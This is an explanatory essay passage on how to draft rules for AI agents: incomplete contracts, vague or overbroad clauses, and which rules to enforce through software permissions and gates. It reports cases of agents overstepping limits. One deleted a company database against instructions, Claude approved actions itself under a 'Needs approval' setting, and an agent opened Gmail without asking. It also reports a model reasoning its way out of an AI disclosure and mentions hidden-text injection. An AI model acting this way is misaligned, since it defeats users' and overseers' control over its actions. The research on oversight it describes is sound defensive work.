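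A model that applies a standard changes this calculation, because it can work out what the standard requires when it acts, with little effort. But the motivated reasoning in the UK AISI replay suggests that the model may not judge neutrally. An agent trying to book viewings might get fewer replies if landlords knew it was an AI, so it would have a reason to conclude that a landlord already knew. The revised clause therefore leaves the model little discretion over whether to give the notice.

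Even a careful drafter will leave some cases uncovered. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this to a problem that economists and legal scholars have long studied. Contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, meaning that they do not specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. An AI system's reward function, the score it is trained to maximise, is incomplete in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models and concludes that a complete contract is infeasible, partly because real applications have too many possible outcomes to list.

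People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and shared norms fill in what the text omits. Someone looking for a flat who asks a human assistant to call landlords doesn't need to say that the calls shouldn't be made at three in the morning. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can interpret its instructions in light of these laws and norms, as people do. OpenAI's 2026 principle that GPT should follow relevant social and professional norms is a step in that direction.

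Existing norms help least with a new deployment mode, which may not have any yet. For example, no custom covers whether an agent may call 200 landlords in an hour and then cancel 199 viewings, because no human assistant could do that. A rule that states its purpose and explicitly provides for unlisted modes can guide the model until a custom develops.

### Broad triggers, vagueness and overreach

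A rule can be broad without being vague. A critic could object that "communicates with someone who is, or may be, a person" is so broad that nobody can tell where it ends, but breadth alone doesn't make a rule's limits unclear. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a rule distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when that detail is supplied. How much behaviour the rule covers is another question. "Every email to a person" is broad and fairly exact, whereas the Elastic License's "substantial set" of features covers less and is harder to apply.

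A drafter can also measure vagueness. Forethought suggests asking whether two people who read the same text would largely agree on which behaviour complies. A drafter could give two colleagues the same 20 cases to judge separately, then rewrite the words behind each disagreement.

Such disagreements can have large effects. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent on airline customer service under a written policy that required it to get the customer's confirmation. By the paper's main reading, 66.3% of the agent's attempts to change a record broke the policy. A more permissive reading of the confirmation clause, which allowed confirmation in batches, lowered the share to 36.8% for the same attempts.

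The charge of overreach is fairer. The SSPL's literal wording covered companies like Fir, and Anthropic's hiring requirements cover a parent choosing a babysitter. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. An unnecessary AI notice adds one sentence for the sender to write, whereas an unnecessary duty under the SSPL could force a company to disclose most of its code.

A drafter can therefore make an easy duty apply in more situations than a burdensome one. A rule could reasonably require the parent to tell the babysitters about the AI without requiring the parent to be qualified to evaluate its ranking. Anthropic's exception for wholly favourable decisions already separates the two duties.

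### Rules that belong in software permissions

Forethought warns against "a fake guardrail", a rule in a specification that the model cannot effectively carry out. It quotes OpenAI's specification, which describes spam and scams as hard to address through model behaviour because they depend on how people use the content afterwards. Other rules are easy for a model to follow but too important to leave to the model.

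*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's working database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Baracaldo calls such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement, because they guide a model but don't guarantee what it will do. Ordinary access controls should enforce concrete policies, such as who may write to a database. For fuzzy policies, such as a ban on flattery, methods that rely on a model's judgement may be the best available, although they sometimes fail.

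A drafter can sort rules by asking whether a program could decide, from recorded facts and before the action runs, whether to allow it. For the flat-hunting agent, the answers might be:

| Rule | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Spend nothing without approval | A payment permission that only the user can grant |
| Send no attachments | The settings of the email tool |
| Begin each first message with the AI notice | The harness, which adds the sentence itself |
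| Do not contact the current landlord | A blocked address, plus prose that covers indirect routes |
| Do not exaggerate the user's income | Training, plus a reviewer that compares the message with the payslips |
| Be considerate to landlords | Training and the specification |

Yu and colleagues measured how well such permissions work. They built a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call without consulting a model. The share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on similar tasks for a shop. The gate checks only tool calls, so it cannot enforce rules about what an agent may say.

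#### Turning prose into permissions

A language model drafted the gate's rules from the written policy, and Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline. One policy clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. As code, it blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. A human reader would have understood that "any action" excluded those two. Another candidate rule would have made the agent ask permission just to check a flight's status.

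Checking the code caught these faults but missed rules that worked as written and still blocked legitimate work. To find those, the researchers ran the rules on records of earlier sessions. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of calls to one tool in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. A drafter can check a prose rule for overreach the same way, by applying it to last month's ordinary cases before it takes effect.

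Even a sound permission can block useful actions. In a banking test, the gate allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or had paid before. No attack sent money to the attacker. But when the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the gate refused because the account number appeared only in that file. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, although the test was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

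Some rules need both code and judgement. *Think Before You Act* (2026) splits an airline's policy into yes-or-no questions for a reviewing model and code that checks whatever can be determined from the records, such as how many hours have passed since a booking. The reviewing model was worst at questions that needed arithmetic or dates.

*Sapien* (2026) confines the model's judgement within fixed limits. If a user asks an agent to summarise a document and email it to Alice, code restricts the agent to reading that document and sending one email to Alice's address. A second model then checks only whether the email faithfully summarises the document. If text hidden in the document tricks the second model, Alice may receive a bad summary, but nobody else receives anything.

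#### Permissions that people can use

Someone also has to set the permissions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit where the agent could act, 15 asked for approval as it worked, and 14 let users write policies. The policies were mostly files of plain instructions, which the agent itself had to interpret and obey. One coding task can produce dozens of approval requests, which encourages the automatic clicking that OpenAI wants to avoid.

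In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and systems that might do better. They checked whether each one required little work from the user, had a formal basis for its rules, and enforced them without depending on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Testers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude sometimes approved actions itself when set to "Needs approval", a label that would lead a user relying on it to expect a person to decide. In one test, it created an email draft without asking. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the testers' request.

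ChatGPT's permissions depended on the deployment mode. In chat, it asked the user to approve every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, the model controls a remote browser. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. The user's mail was equally private in both modes, but the permission protected only one way of reaching it. A permission defined by its effect, such as "read this person's mail", would have to cover the browser, the direct connection and any other agent that might fetch the mail.
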